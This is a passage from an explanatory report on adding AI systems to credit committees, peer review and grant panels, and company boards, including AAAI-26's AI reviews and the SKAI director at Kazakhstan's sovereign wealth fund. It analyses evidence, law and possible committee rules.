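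Some of the guidance would suit an AI member anyway. It recommends *effective challenge*, in which experts examine a model critically throughout its life. They need enough knowledge to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. The third condition is easy to neglect. An analyst may see that the AI is too generous to firms with one big customer, but have no influence over the head of lending who bought it. The agencies also tell banks to consider risks across models that share data or assumptions, which would cover the use of one LLM to draft, score and advise.

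Banks often buy such systems, and the seller may not reveal the code or the data behind them. The agencies still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a bought model and to validate it, normally before first use. A bank could test an LLM by giving it old loan files and comparing its recommendations with what happened. But if the LLM's training data includes news that a borrower later failed, the test measures memory rather than judgement, so the bank would need loans whose outcomes became known only after the model was trained.

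The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes once the model is in use, which takes a long time with large loans. Suppose the committee makes ten loans in a year over the AI's objections. If the objections don't predict default and each loan has the ordinary 2% chance of defaulting within a year, there is an 82% chance that none will. If the objections predict default very well and each loan has a 6% chance, there is still a 54% chance that none will. A year without defaults is the most likely result either way, so it would be weak evidence that the members were right to override the AI. Refused loans are even harder to learn from, because the bank never finds out whether those borrowers would have repaid.

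## Peer review and grant panels

A scientific conference is more likely than a bank to discover that a rejection was a mistake, because many rejected papers later appear elsewhere.

Conferences and research funders rely on *peer review*, in which researchers assess each other's papers or proposals. Reviewers usually write separately, and many never meet. Nobody expects them to agree, since one may admire an idea while another finds a gap in the proof. A senior researcher, or a programme officer at a funder, then reads the reviews and makes or recommends the decision. That person can side with one enthusiastic reviewer against three lukewarm ones.

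Members of a peer review or grant panel form their first opinions independently, and a dissenter's objection stays on file in the dissenter's own words. An AI is easy to add because its review is one more document to read and takes up no meeting time.

### The AI review at AAAI-26

Conferences have a strong reason to try this. AAAI, a large conference on AI research, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the conference also gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. They built the system they were evaluating, and OpenAI donated the use of its GPT-5 model.

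The system went through each paper five times, looking in turn at its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check a calculation and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked it against the paper, and revised it. Together, the reviews took less than a day, and each cost under $1. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) reports that, before the conference, the organisers tested the system on papers with deliberate errors and on papers containing text meant to manipulate it.

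The AI review appeared in the first of two phases, alongside at least two human reviews. It was clearly labeled, didn't include a score or recommendation, and didn't replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members read all the reviews and decided which papers went on to the second phase, where each paper got more human reviews and its authors could respond.

Leaving out the score was sensible because scores are easy to average, and a chair in a hurry could have counted the AI's as another vote. But a long list of weaknesses can still imply a verdict, especially next to a two-paragraph human review.

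Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. These were the main differences:

| Quality of the review | AI's lead over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
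| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoided wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoided technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoided overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

People chose whether to respond, and authors favoured the AI more than reviewers did. This may be partly because the AI never recommended rejecting a paper, while human reviewers gave some low scores, and an author who has just received one is unlikely to praise that reviewer's thoroughness.

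The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Other complaints were that it misread equations and tables and that it buried important problems among trivial ones. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found no invented references and only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

They also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single instruction to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about significance (45%). The pass devoted to significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the system left some of the errors it had found out of its final review. LLMs both planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the results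 are weak evidence of how well the system catches mistakes that an LLM wouldn't think of.

### Whether reviewers changed their minds

In 13.8% of responses, reviewers and senior members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while in 55.6% they said it had not. The share of papers affected can be larger than 13.8%, because each paper has several reviewers. If two reviewers each have an independent 13.8% chance of changing their minds, at least one of them does so on about a quarter of papers. In practice the changes would often go in the same direction, since both reviewers read the same AI review.

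The true effect could be larger or smaller. People are poor at noticing what has influenced them, as the bystanders in Darley and Latané's experiment were, and the survey opened before the final discussion of papers in the second phase. Every paper had an AI review, so decisions could not be compared with those on papers without one. The survey also provides very little evidence about area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept and have the most power over the result. They submitted only 12 responses about AI reviews.

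Respondents thought the AI noticed different things from human reviewers. About 47% agreed that it had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. An extra opinion is most useful when it differs in this way, provided that the human reviewers write theirs first.

A randomised trial at another AI conference, ICLR 2025, gives firmer evidence of influence, although its AI had a different job. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a system that commented on people's reviews, for example when a criticism was too vague to act on. It sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, about an hour after each reviewer submitted. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

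*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a trial of AI feedback in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, making them 80 words longer and more informative. Reviewers also participated more actively in later exchanges with authors. The trial shows that AI can get reviewers to explain themselves better. It is much weaker evidence that AI changes their opinion of a paper, because the feedback concerned the review and played no part in the acceptance decision.

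In 2026 ICML, a third AI conference, used AI even earlier in the process. Authors could send in a paper before the deadline and get AI comments within about half an hour, and ICML kept these comments from reviewers and chairs. About 4,500 papers went through the programme. An author can fix a wrong equation this way without the AI's opinion reaching the panel, so the official tool doesn't threaten reviewers' independence, though reviewers' own use of AI still might.

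### Reviewers who privately use the same model

Many reviewers already consult AI without telling anyone. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an analysis that found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of reviews at an earlier ICLR. According to the headline of a 2026 *Nature* article cited by Biswas and colleagues, more than half of researchers use AI for peer review, "often against guidance".

*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, calls this "shadow AI" and warns that reviewers who rely on similar models make correlated errors. These errors do the same harm as on a credit committee, but a chair who receives four signed reviews is even less likely to notice them.

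As AI use becomes more common, it is more likely that two or more reviewers of the same paper will use it. If each of four reviewers independently has a 15.8% chance of using AI, two or more will use it on 12% of papers. If each has a 50% chance, the figure rises to 69%. These are upper limits on how often reviewers of a paper rely on the same model's judgment, because some only ask the model to correct their English and others use different models.

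An official AI review can make the confusion worse. If the labelled AI review and two human reviews all call a paper's contribution minor, the chair might see three separate judgements even though both humans had asked much the same model. But the chair can't infer copying from agreement alone. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes an earlier study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' did with each other.

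The danger is greatest for opinions that the chair cannot check. If three reviews report the same faulty proof, the chair can read the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the reviewers found the fault independently. But when the reviews all call the work unoriginal, the chair may have little to go on except the number of reviewers who think so. According to the respondents, the AI at AAAI was also worst at judging originality.

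### Screening proposals in Barcelona

Funders can use AI before the panel sees a proposal. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, has piloted an algorithm that looks for immature proposals and suggests to a human overseer that the foundation remove them before peer review. Its staff members Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer had presented the pilot by September 2024, in *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024).

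Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives figures for a later round of "la Caixa" Foundation grants. The foundation combined three algorithms trained on successful past applications, which flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two people reviewed these and reinstated 46, leaving 76 rejected and 638 for specialist reviewers. According to the foundation's *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million* (2025), 34 projects won funding of up to €1 million each.

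The two people overrode the algorithms in 38% of the flagged cases, so the human check clearly had an effect, but it is harder to tell whether they overrode them often enough. They knew that an algorithm had doubted each proposal they saw, which may have made ordinary weaknesses look worse. The foundation could test this by mixing in some unflagged proposals without saying which they are. If the two people also rejected many of those, the 76 rejections would be weaker evidence that the algorithms had flagged the right proposals.

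The funding results for the 46 reinstated proposals would also be informative, but only to a limited extent. About 5% of the proposals that reached the specialists won funding. If the reinstated ones were as good as the rest, two or three of them should have won, but there would still be an 8% chance that none did. The foundation would need several years of results to learn whether the algorithms were flagging the right proposals.

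Screening cut the specialists' workload by only 11%. If the 76 rejected proposals had been as good as the others, about four of them would have won grants. The real number is probably lower, since two people had agreed that they were weak, but nobody can work it out from later results because most of these projects will never take place without the money.

An algorithm trained on past winners can learn which subjects and styles earlier panels happened to favour, as well as what a finished proposal looks like. The panel cannot correct for that bias if it never receives the proposal, so the two human checkers have to recognise unusual work that deserves the panel's consideration.

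### How well models judge research

An AI that finds errors in a paper may still be poor at choosing between research plans, which is a grant panel's main task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of LLM-written proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers had rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. The paper estimates that another researcher would do so in 77%. Almost all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

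Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. This implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but these pairs most resemble a funding call, where every applicant responds to the same announcement.

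The human figure of 77% overstates how well real panels would do, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers felt strongly confident after discussion and gave clearly different scores. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time. A funder also has to decide contested cases, where an AI that disagrees with a reviewer is not necessarily wrong. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the reader's estimate, and the models could not search the web.

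Models do much better at designing research than at choosing it. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% CI 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

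*rTaste* (2026) found a similar gap within the same systems. AI agents were better at proposing small experiments than at forecasting which of their proposals would work. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate but did not measurably improve when the agents were allowed to read and search further.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on the work of the research group Epoch AI's own staff, including planning research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit that was too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which is the kind of mistake a reviewer has to catch in other people's papers.

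*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the follow-up a month later, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. LLMs used as judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. This is worrying when they judge proposals, because many applicants now draft theirs with the same models. An applicant who writes without AI could lose marks for it without anyone on the panel knowing why.

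A conference has better grounds for adding an AI review than a funder has for letting AI rank proposals. An AI can find faults in a submitted paper's proofs, tables and code, and people can then confirm them. A proposal mostly contains a question and a plan, and the evidence so far is that models are good at improving the plan but unreliable at judging which questions are worth funding.

### Who answers for a wrongful rejection

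Scientific panels place responsibility on people. At AAAI, the senior members and area chairs could consider the AI's review, but they recommended which papers to accept. ICLR's rules for 2026 made reviewers responsible for whatever they submitted, including anything an LLM wrote, and required them to disclose LLM use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further in 2023 and barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly because uploading a proposal to a chatbot breaches confidentiality. To address that risk, AAAI had OpenAI agree not to retain the papers.

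Such rules make it clear whom to blame when a reviewer pastes in a false criticism, but they are hard to enforce when reviewers hide their use of AI. A chair who rejects a paper because of a flaw that only the AI reported should at least confirm that the flaw exists. With thousands of papers to decide in a few weeks, some chairs probably won't do this, and it is also hard to check whether they have.

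How easily authors can learn about the AI's part depends on where it entered the review process. At AAAI, authors could read the labelled AI review. At ICLR, they could not see the AI feedback that had led a reviewer to rewrite a review, though that feedback had no formal role in the decision. If a reviewer secretly used a chatbot, the author can only guess from the review's style.

The "la Caixa" Foundation announces its use of the algorithm in advance. According to fundsforNGOs, the foundation said that for a later call it would combine algorithmic analysis with the judgement of two human evaluators. Its guidelines for the 2026 call also provide for feedback to project leaders. Useful feedback to a rejected applicant would include whether the algorithm had flagged the proposal and what the two people then found wrong with it, since "low chance of selection" doesn't identify anything the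 applicant could correct.

The SCHUFA judgment probably wouldn't help an applicant whose proposal was flagged, because a flag didn't settle the outcome. The foundation's staff reinstated more than a third of the flagged proposals.

Applicants can usually contest a rejection more easily when their complaint is about a fact. The NIH, for example, lets them appeal over factual errors, bias, conflicts of interest or reviewers' lack of expertise, but not over a difference of scientific opinion alone. An applicant can show that a table was misread without knowing whether a person or an AI misread it. But if a reviewer called the project unoriginal because of a model's poor assessment of originality, the applicant would be disputing an opinion and would have no ground for appeal.

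The timing of an objection matters as much as its grounds. AAAI let authors respond to the AI review only if their paper reached the second phase. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the AI's criticisms with the rejection, too late to tell the committee about an error such as a misread equation.

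## Company boards and the AI director in Kazakhstan

None of the AI members of working committees described so far had a vote. But in October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI called SKAI had joined its board of directors as an independent voting member.

The board oversees a fund that controls many of Kazakhstan's largest companies in oil and gas, uranium, transport, telecommunications and electricity, according to Smolina's *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (2026). The prime minister chairs the board. The other members have been the fund's chief executive, four independent directors, SKAI and, most of the time, an official from the president's office.

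### How SKAI joined the board

The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI on 26 September 2025. The system uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and analyses laws, internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna explained when it presented the system that it runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, so that the data stay in the country.

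The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI as a system that processes financial and market data in real time, forecasts risks, and produces recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. It says SKAI reduces "the influence of human factors", but doesn't mention any test of its judgement. Botagoz Marabai reported for Euronews that the developers of Alem LLM claim it handles Kazakh better than ChatGPT and Gemini do, but that isn't evidence that it can tell whether a gas pipeline is worth building. A model can also learn from old decisions what the board usually approves, but this is useful only if the board was usually right.

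The government's account of SKAI's first meeting contains its only published contribution, a set of figures on the fund's purchases from domestic producers:

| First nine months | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of purchases | 411 billion tenge | 721 billion tenge |
| Contracts | 414 | 7,227 |
| Producers | 516 | 497 |

The 2024 column can hardly be right, since 516 producers would normally need at least 516 contracts. Somebody may have introduced the mistake when writing the press release, but a careful director would have queried it. A director might also have asked why the money went to slightly fewer firms, with the average producer's sales to the fund rising from about 0.8 billion tenge in the first period to 1.45 billion in the second. Neither point appears in the account. The summary it attributes to SKAI could have been produced with a spreadsheet, and it concerned a goal that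 the prime minister had stressed at the same meeting.

### Independent director or pilot project

Official documents differ on whether SKAI is an independent director. In its announcement, the fund called SKAI independent. It also told the stock exchange that SKAI had been elected as an independent director, according to Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis from the Central Asian law firm Unicase. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists four people as independent directors and SKAI simply as a member.

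The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) includes SKAI when it counts the board's members. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) put the board at six people before SKAI was counted. After another person joined in December, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) gave the total as "eight people", made up of seven humans and SKAI.

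The most cautious description comes from a June 2026 draft document for a Hong Kong share listing of the national railway company, which the fund owns. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* lists SKAI separately from the four independent directors and calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis". This wording probably deserves the most weight, even in a draft, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in a listing document but face little legal risk from an enthusiastic press release.

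The label matters because independent directors are there to check the managers. Kazakh law requires them to make up at least 30% of a board, and the four human independent directors are already half of this one, so the fund gains nothing legally by calling SKAI independent. Counting SKAI as a fifth would raise the share to 62.5%, slightly above the 60% maximum that the fund's governance code recommends.

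SKAI is also not independent in the ordinary sense, because the fund develops it and one of the fund's companies hosts it. A person would not count as independent if the managers had trained them, chose what they read and could remove them at will. SKAI had no seat on the audit committee, which only independent directors may join. That committee met 20 times in 2025 and reviewed 51 matters, so the board did much of its close checking without SKAI.

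According to its *Annual Report 2025*, Samruk-Kazyna also uses the name SKAI for a set of assistants in seven areas, including procurement, finance and investments, and plans to combine them into one. If managers draft a proposal with one of these assistants and the SKAI on the board then assesses it, the two may well make the same errors, as could happen at a bank that uses one model for every step of a loan.

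### Six meetings and no published vote

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The annual report attributes all members' absences to "objective reasons", which doesn't explain why software would miss a meeting. The missed meeting may have been an early one. On 2 October the board decided to issue ten shares for about 3.9 billion tenge in total, according to KASE's *SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors decides to issue 10 common shares* (2025). The fund announced the same day that it planned to use SKAI at the next meeting.

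The annual report's account of the board and the government's reports of board meetings don't record any votes by SKAI, reasons for its votes, or disagreements with the other members. Companies seldom publish how individual directors vote, and the human members' votes are missing too, so the omission is not suspicious. But outsiders can't tell whether SKAI has ever opposed a proposal, or even whether it has voted. The annual report's list of the board's improvements for 2025 describes AI that processes information and prepares recommendations "to support decision‑making", which is the work of an adviser.

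SKAI has been less prominent since. *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2026), a press release about an August 2026 meeting, again covers purchases from domestic producers but doesn't mention SKAI. This is weak evidence that SKAI's role has shrunk, because a press release can leave out things that the minutes would record, and Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as a board member that month.

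If SKAI does vote, its vote could decide the outcome. The board decides by simple majority, and at most six people took part in any of SKAI's meetings in 2025. A seventh, an official who joined in December, attended none of the three meetings held after that. If the six had split 3–3, SKAI's vote would have broken the tie. Such splits are probably rare on a board that the prime minister chairs.

The prime minister's presence is also the best argument for giving an AI a vote here. A human director may hesitate to oppose the head of the government. An AI has no career to protect, and its dissent could make it easier for others to dissent, as an ally's did in Asch's experiments. But the government elected SKAI and can remove it, and the people who run the system can change its instructions. A published vote against the chair would be better evidence of SKAI's independence than any title.

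### Whether an AI can be a director in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies seems to rule out an AI director. Under Article 54(1), in the official translation in Adilet's *On joint stock companies*, "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors". When the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders raised the matter, the fund pointed to a separate statute that governs it, in which Article 8(1) provides that the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. The fund seems to argue that the government may elect any member it chooses, human or not.

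Ospanov disagrees. The fund's statute keeps ordinary company law in force unless the statute provides otherwise, and Article 8(1) specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible. If the article overrode the eligibility rule, the government could presumably elect a company as a director too, which Kazakhstan's domestic company law does not allow.

Ospanov has the stronger argument. A bus company's right to choose its own drivers doesn't allow it to hire one without a licence. Samruk-Kazyna also says in its own sustainability report that its criteria for electing directors follow the law on joint-stock companies, which further weakens its case. The fund's best reply is that the legislature wrote a special statute because the fund is a special company. But lawmakers who wanted to admit a non-human director would probably have said so in the statute, which predates SKAI by more than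 a decade.

The board's use of absentee ballots creates another difficulty. In 2025 it held 16 of its 21 meetings this way, with members returning written votes instead of meeting. Only five meetings were in person, so at least one of SKAI's six must have been by ballot, and probably more were. Ospanov asks who would sign for SKAI, since Article 54(1) also forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else.

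If SKAI is not legally a director, its vote doesn't count. If it is, a person who fills in its ballot may be doing something that a director must do personally. The fund could answer that the person only writes down a vote SKAI has already produced, as a secretary might for a director with a broken arm. That would be convincing if the fund could show that SKAI produced the vote and nobody altered it, but less so if the same person had also chosen which papers to upload and how to word the question. Whoever signs also risks becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for a bad decision over which they had little control.

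### What a disputed vote could undo

An invalid vote matters most when the result depends on it. The table assumes simple majority voting and a court that strikes out only SKAI's vote:

| Votes of the people | SKAI's vote | Count with SKAI | Count without SKAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 2 against | For | 5–2, passes | 4–2, passes |
| 3 for, 3 against | For | 4–3, passes | 3–3, tied |
| 4 for, 3 against | Against | 4–4, tied | 4–3, passes |

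In the first case, a court would have good reason to leave the decision alone. In the second, the board would have approved something without a majority of its lawful members. The third is easy to overlook because SKAI would have blocked a decision that most of the people wanted. Ospanov also warns that a ballot without SKAI might fall short of a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. This risk was small in 2025, because five people took part in all 21 meetings and they made up more than half of the board.

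Few people could bring such a case. According to Ospanov, Article 58 of the company law lets a director challenge a decision made in breach of the rules if the director voted against it or took no part. A shareholder can challenge a decision that harms the shareholder's interests or the company's. But the government is the only shareholder, and it would be challenging the vote of a director it had elected, so it would have less motive than a director who had just lost a 4–3 vote on a large sale.

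The board decides on bond issues, large debts, and purchases or sales of 10% or more of another company, so if a court annulled one of these decisions, the people who bought the bonds or shares would bear the loss. Ospanov advises investors to consider asking the fund for a written promise of compensation in case SKAI's participation invalidates a decision, and to seek confirmation from the authorities that such decisions are lawful. Negotiating these protections costs money even if nobody ever sues. The benefit of SKAI's vote is harder to identify, because the vote did not determine the outcome of any published decision.

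### American directors and the right to rely on advice

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is just as strict about who may be a director. Section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, which excludes companies as well as software. A Delaware board can still use an AI as an adviser, so the more practical question is whether the law protects directors who follow the AI's advice.

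Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. The statute calls such an expert a "person", so an AI doesn't obviously qualify. If the finance director checks an AI's valuation of a company and presents it to the board, the other directors are relying on an officer in the usual way. It is less clear whom they are relying on if the AI gives its valuation directly to the board. They might argue that they relied on the firm that supplied the system, but that firm probably never looked at the deal.

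Directors have to think about the advice they receive, even when it comes from a person. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's board approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The directors did not ask how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and held that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors who accept a price from an AI without asking what assumptions it rests on would be in much the same position, with less excuse, because they can ask an AI as many questions as they like.

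But directors seldom pay for carelessness out of their own pockets. After the Trans Union case, Delaware allowed companies to protect directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. The protection does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, and shareholders can still ask a court to stop a deal. Fear of paying damages is therefore a weaker check on deference to an AI than it may seem. Directors' concern for their reputations and the prospect of explaining a failed purchase to angry shareholders may be stronger checks.

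### Seats without a vote

Most of these legal problems disappear if the AI has no vote. Aiden Insight, an AI developed by the technology company G42, is an observer on the board of the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC. It follows discussions as they happen, identifies the main themes, and offers analysis and recommendations. Because an observer is not a director, the rules on who may be a director don't apply, and nobody has to sign a ballot for it. If a court or a software fault removed Aiden, every past decision would still have the same number of valid votes.

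An AI without a vote can be at least as powerful as one with a vote. A system that comments throughout a meeting has many chances to change other people's votes, while SKAI's vote is one of seven or eight. The board is also less likely to notice when a remark has decided something than when a vote has.

An algorithm called Vital joined the board of Deep Knowledge Ventures in Hong Kong in 2014. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later told the press that the board had agreed not to make investments without Vital's support. Other members can usually outvote a director, but under this rule they could not outvote Vital when it opposed a deal. The human directors could have dropped the rule at any time, so they remained responsible for its results.

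A private company in Hong Kong can have another company as a director, as long as at least one director is human. Even under this looser rule, an AI cannot be a director, because it is not a legal person. Where companies can be directors, a board could elect one that always votes as its AI recommends. But that company would have human managers and could be sued, so the AI would be advising a director rather than serving as one.

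On this evidence, the fund gained too little from giving SKAI a vote to justify the risk of disputes over the board's decisions. As an observer or adviser, SKAI could have presented the same figures and made the same recommendations without that risk. It would have lost only the power to change a close result, and there is not yet good reason to give that power to a system whose judgement nobody has publicly tested.

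### The arrests of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, and the head of the national railway company on suspicion of a corruption offence. A court approved their arrest two days later, according to *Будут под арестом* (2026), a report in the Kazakh newspaper Время. Investigators had not disclosed any details by 18 November, when the report was published. Zhakupov sat on the board with SKAI and had publicly described it as a "quantum leap". Nothing published links SKAI to the case, and suspicion does not prove that either man did anything wrong.

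On 1 December the government appointed a new chief executive, and President Tokayev called for a reform of the fund. Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that Tokayev complained of ineffective boards and conflicts of interest in procurement. The fund writes its own purchasing rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance. Its own companies are on both sides of 57% of its purchases without competition. The government has a month to prepare the reform and until the end of March 2027 to assess the performance of the fund's managers. Accounts of the president's meeting don't mention SKAI, so it is unclear whether the reformed board will include it.

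Suppose a new chief executive, at this fund or another, wants to know why the board missed a problem. The human directors can explain what they knew, whom they asked and why they were satisfied, though their memories may be selective. An AI's explanation may not match what produced its recommendation, as can happen when an AI refuses a loan, so an investigator would need to run the case again. That requires the same version of the model and saved copies of its instructions, the papers it received and its original answer.

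An investigator could not determine from those files why the AI lacked a piece of information. A director who distrusts a manager's figures can call the auditor or visit the site, but an AI in SKAI's position relies mostly on the data the company gives it. If managers left a suspicious contract out of those data, an investigator could not judge the AI by its failure to notice the contract. The people who chose the data would have to explain the omission, and the other directors would have to explain why the AI's silence reassured them.

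## Rules for a committee with an AI member

A board can more easily explain why it relied on an AI if it decided in advance what the AI may do and what members must write down. Nobody has compared the possible rules on working committees, so the case for each rests on laboratory experiments, arithmetic and a few reports from companies.

### Whether the AI votes

If the AI has no vote, nobody can challenge a decision on the ground that an AI voted, and people decide every close result. The committee loses some accuracy when its human members split evenly and the AI is the better judge. Denying the AI a vote also does little to reduce deference to it, since the chatroom groups that followed COMPAS did so even though it had no vote.

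An AI without a vote can still change how a board works. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, reports a talk by the consultant Brandon Hutcheson about an unnamed family-owned company in Europe. An AI attended the company's board meetings, where it challenged assumptions and measured how long each director spoke and how quickly the board agreed. It made no recommendations. Within four meetings, the two most talkative directors' share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half. The board also took about twice as long to agree on contested items.

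This is a consultant's account of a single client, with no comparison board. On contested items, a third of the directors had been writing down doubts that they did not voice. This almost stopped, which may mean that directors began to voice their doubts or that they stopped writing them in notes the AI could read.

A compromise is to give the AI a vote that can never change the outcome. A bank could try to do this by approving a loan only if it has a majority of the people and a majority of all votes, including the AI's. This works with four people and no casting vote, because a loan that three of them support passes whatever the AI does, and a 2–2 split fails. But with five people, the AI can block a loan they support 3–2 by voting against it, which makes the total 3–3.

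It is simpler to count only the people's votes and record the AI's opinion beside them. If the AI agreed with the majority, calling its opinion a vote would only make a 3–1 decision look like 4–1.

### When the AI speaks

Asking members to write down their views before they hear the AI protects their independence, and it has the best evidence of any rule here. The simulated medical groups that combined separate judgements did better than people or models alone, and the Mainz board used a similar order with real patients. The main drawback is the time it takes. If four members each spend five minutes per case on a form, 200 cases a year take about 67 hours of their combined time.

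Members may also defend a view because they have written it down. This is less likely if only the secretary sees the forms before the discussion. The forms should include a confidence rating, which *More Isn't Always Better* collected on a seven-point scale before and after the AI's advice. A member whose confidence drops from 6 to 3 has responded to the AI even if their vote stays the same.

The AI could instead speak first, but only to check that the papers are complete. It would list missing documents and ask questions without recommending anything. On the furniture loan, it could ask what happens if the biggest customer leaves, which the memorandum omitted. However, in the experiment with 281 groups, the AI that asked for facts drew out more of them without improving decisions. Members might also assume its list is complete and look less hard for other gaps. A pointed question can also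 reveal what the AI would recommend.

These two rules are compatible because the AI can ask questions a week before the meeting and give its opinion only after the other members have written theirs.

### Objecting, drafting and owning the decision

A committee can tell the AI to argue against the favoured option, to guard against easy agreement. In experiments so far, such objections made junior members more comfortable but did not clearly change results. A committee could reasonably ask for an objection only when the written views are unanimous, because then it has no dissenter of its own, though nobody seems to have tested this.

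Using a separate system to draft the papers is meant to keep the same error from appearing in both the memorandum and the AI's opinion. The bank has to pay for two systems, and they may still run on the same model or make the same mistakes. It can check for shared mistakes by running both on old files. If each is wrong on 30 of 200 files and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about four or five of the same files. If they share 20, the second system provides little protection.

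The committee can also name one person to own the decision. This member makes sure somebody has checked the important facts, can postpone the vote, and must be able to explain the result. The best evidence comes from teams of AI agents, in which naming a safety lead worked better than telling every agent it was responsible. People may respond differently, and the other members may become less careful once somebody else has the job. The owner of a loan decision should not be the lender who brought the loan in, and needs enough time and authority to avoid becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

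### Reasons for following the AI as well as overriding it

Many organisations would naturally ask members to justify a decision only when they override the AI. This rule would make following the AI the safe choice, even for a member who thinks it is probably wrong.

Suppose a member values a right decision *B* more than a wrong one, and values avoiding the effort and exposure to blame of justifying an override at *c*. The member thinks the AI is wrong with probability *p*. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding is worthwhile only if (2*p* − 1)*B* is greater than *c*, so *p* must exceed ½ + *c*/(2*B*). If *c* is a fifth of *B*, the member will follow the AI unless it seems more than 60% likely to be wrong. The committee then loses the benefit of the member's judgement whenever *p* is between 50% and 60%.

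If a committee must give reasons of the same length whether it follows or overrides the AI, *c* applies to both choices and the threshold returns to 50%. But writing reasons for every decision takes longer. If a committee decides 200 cases a year, overrides the AI in 20 of them, and needs 15 minutes to write reasons for a case, it would spend five hours a year justifying only the overrides, or 50 hours justifying every decision.

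To save time, the committee could ask for reasons whenever it departs from the AI and in only 20 randomly chosen cases where it follows the AI. That would take ten hours, but it would leave most of the bias in place, because a member who follows the AI would have only a one-in-nine chance of having to give a reason. Writing three-minute reasons for all 200 cases would also take ten hours and would treat following the AI and departing from it equally.

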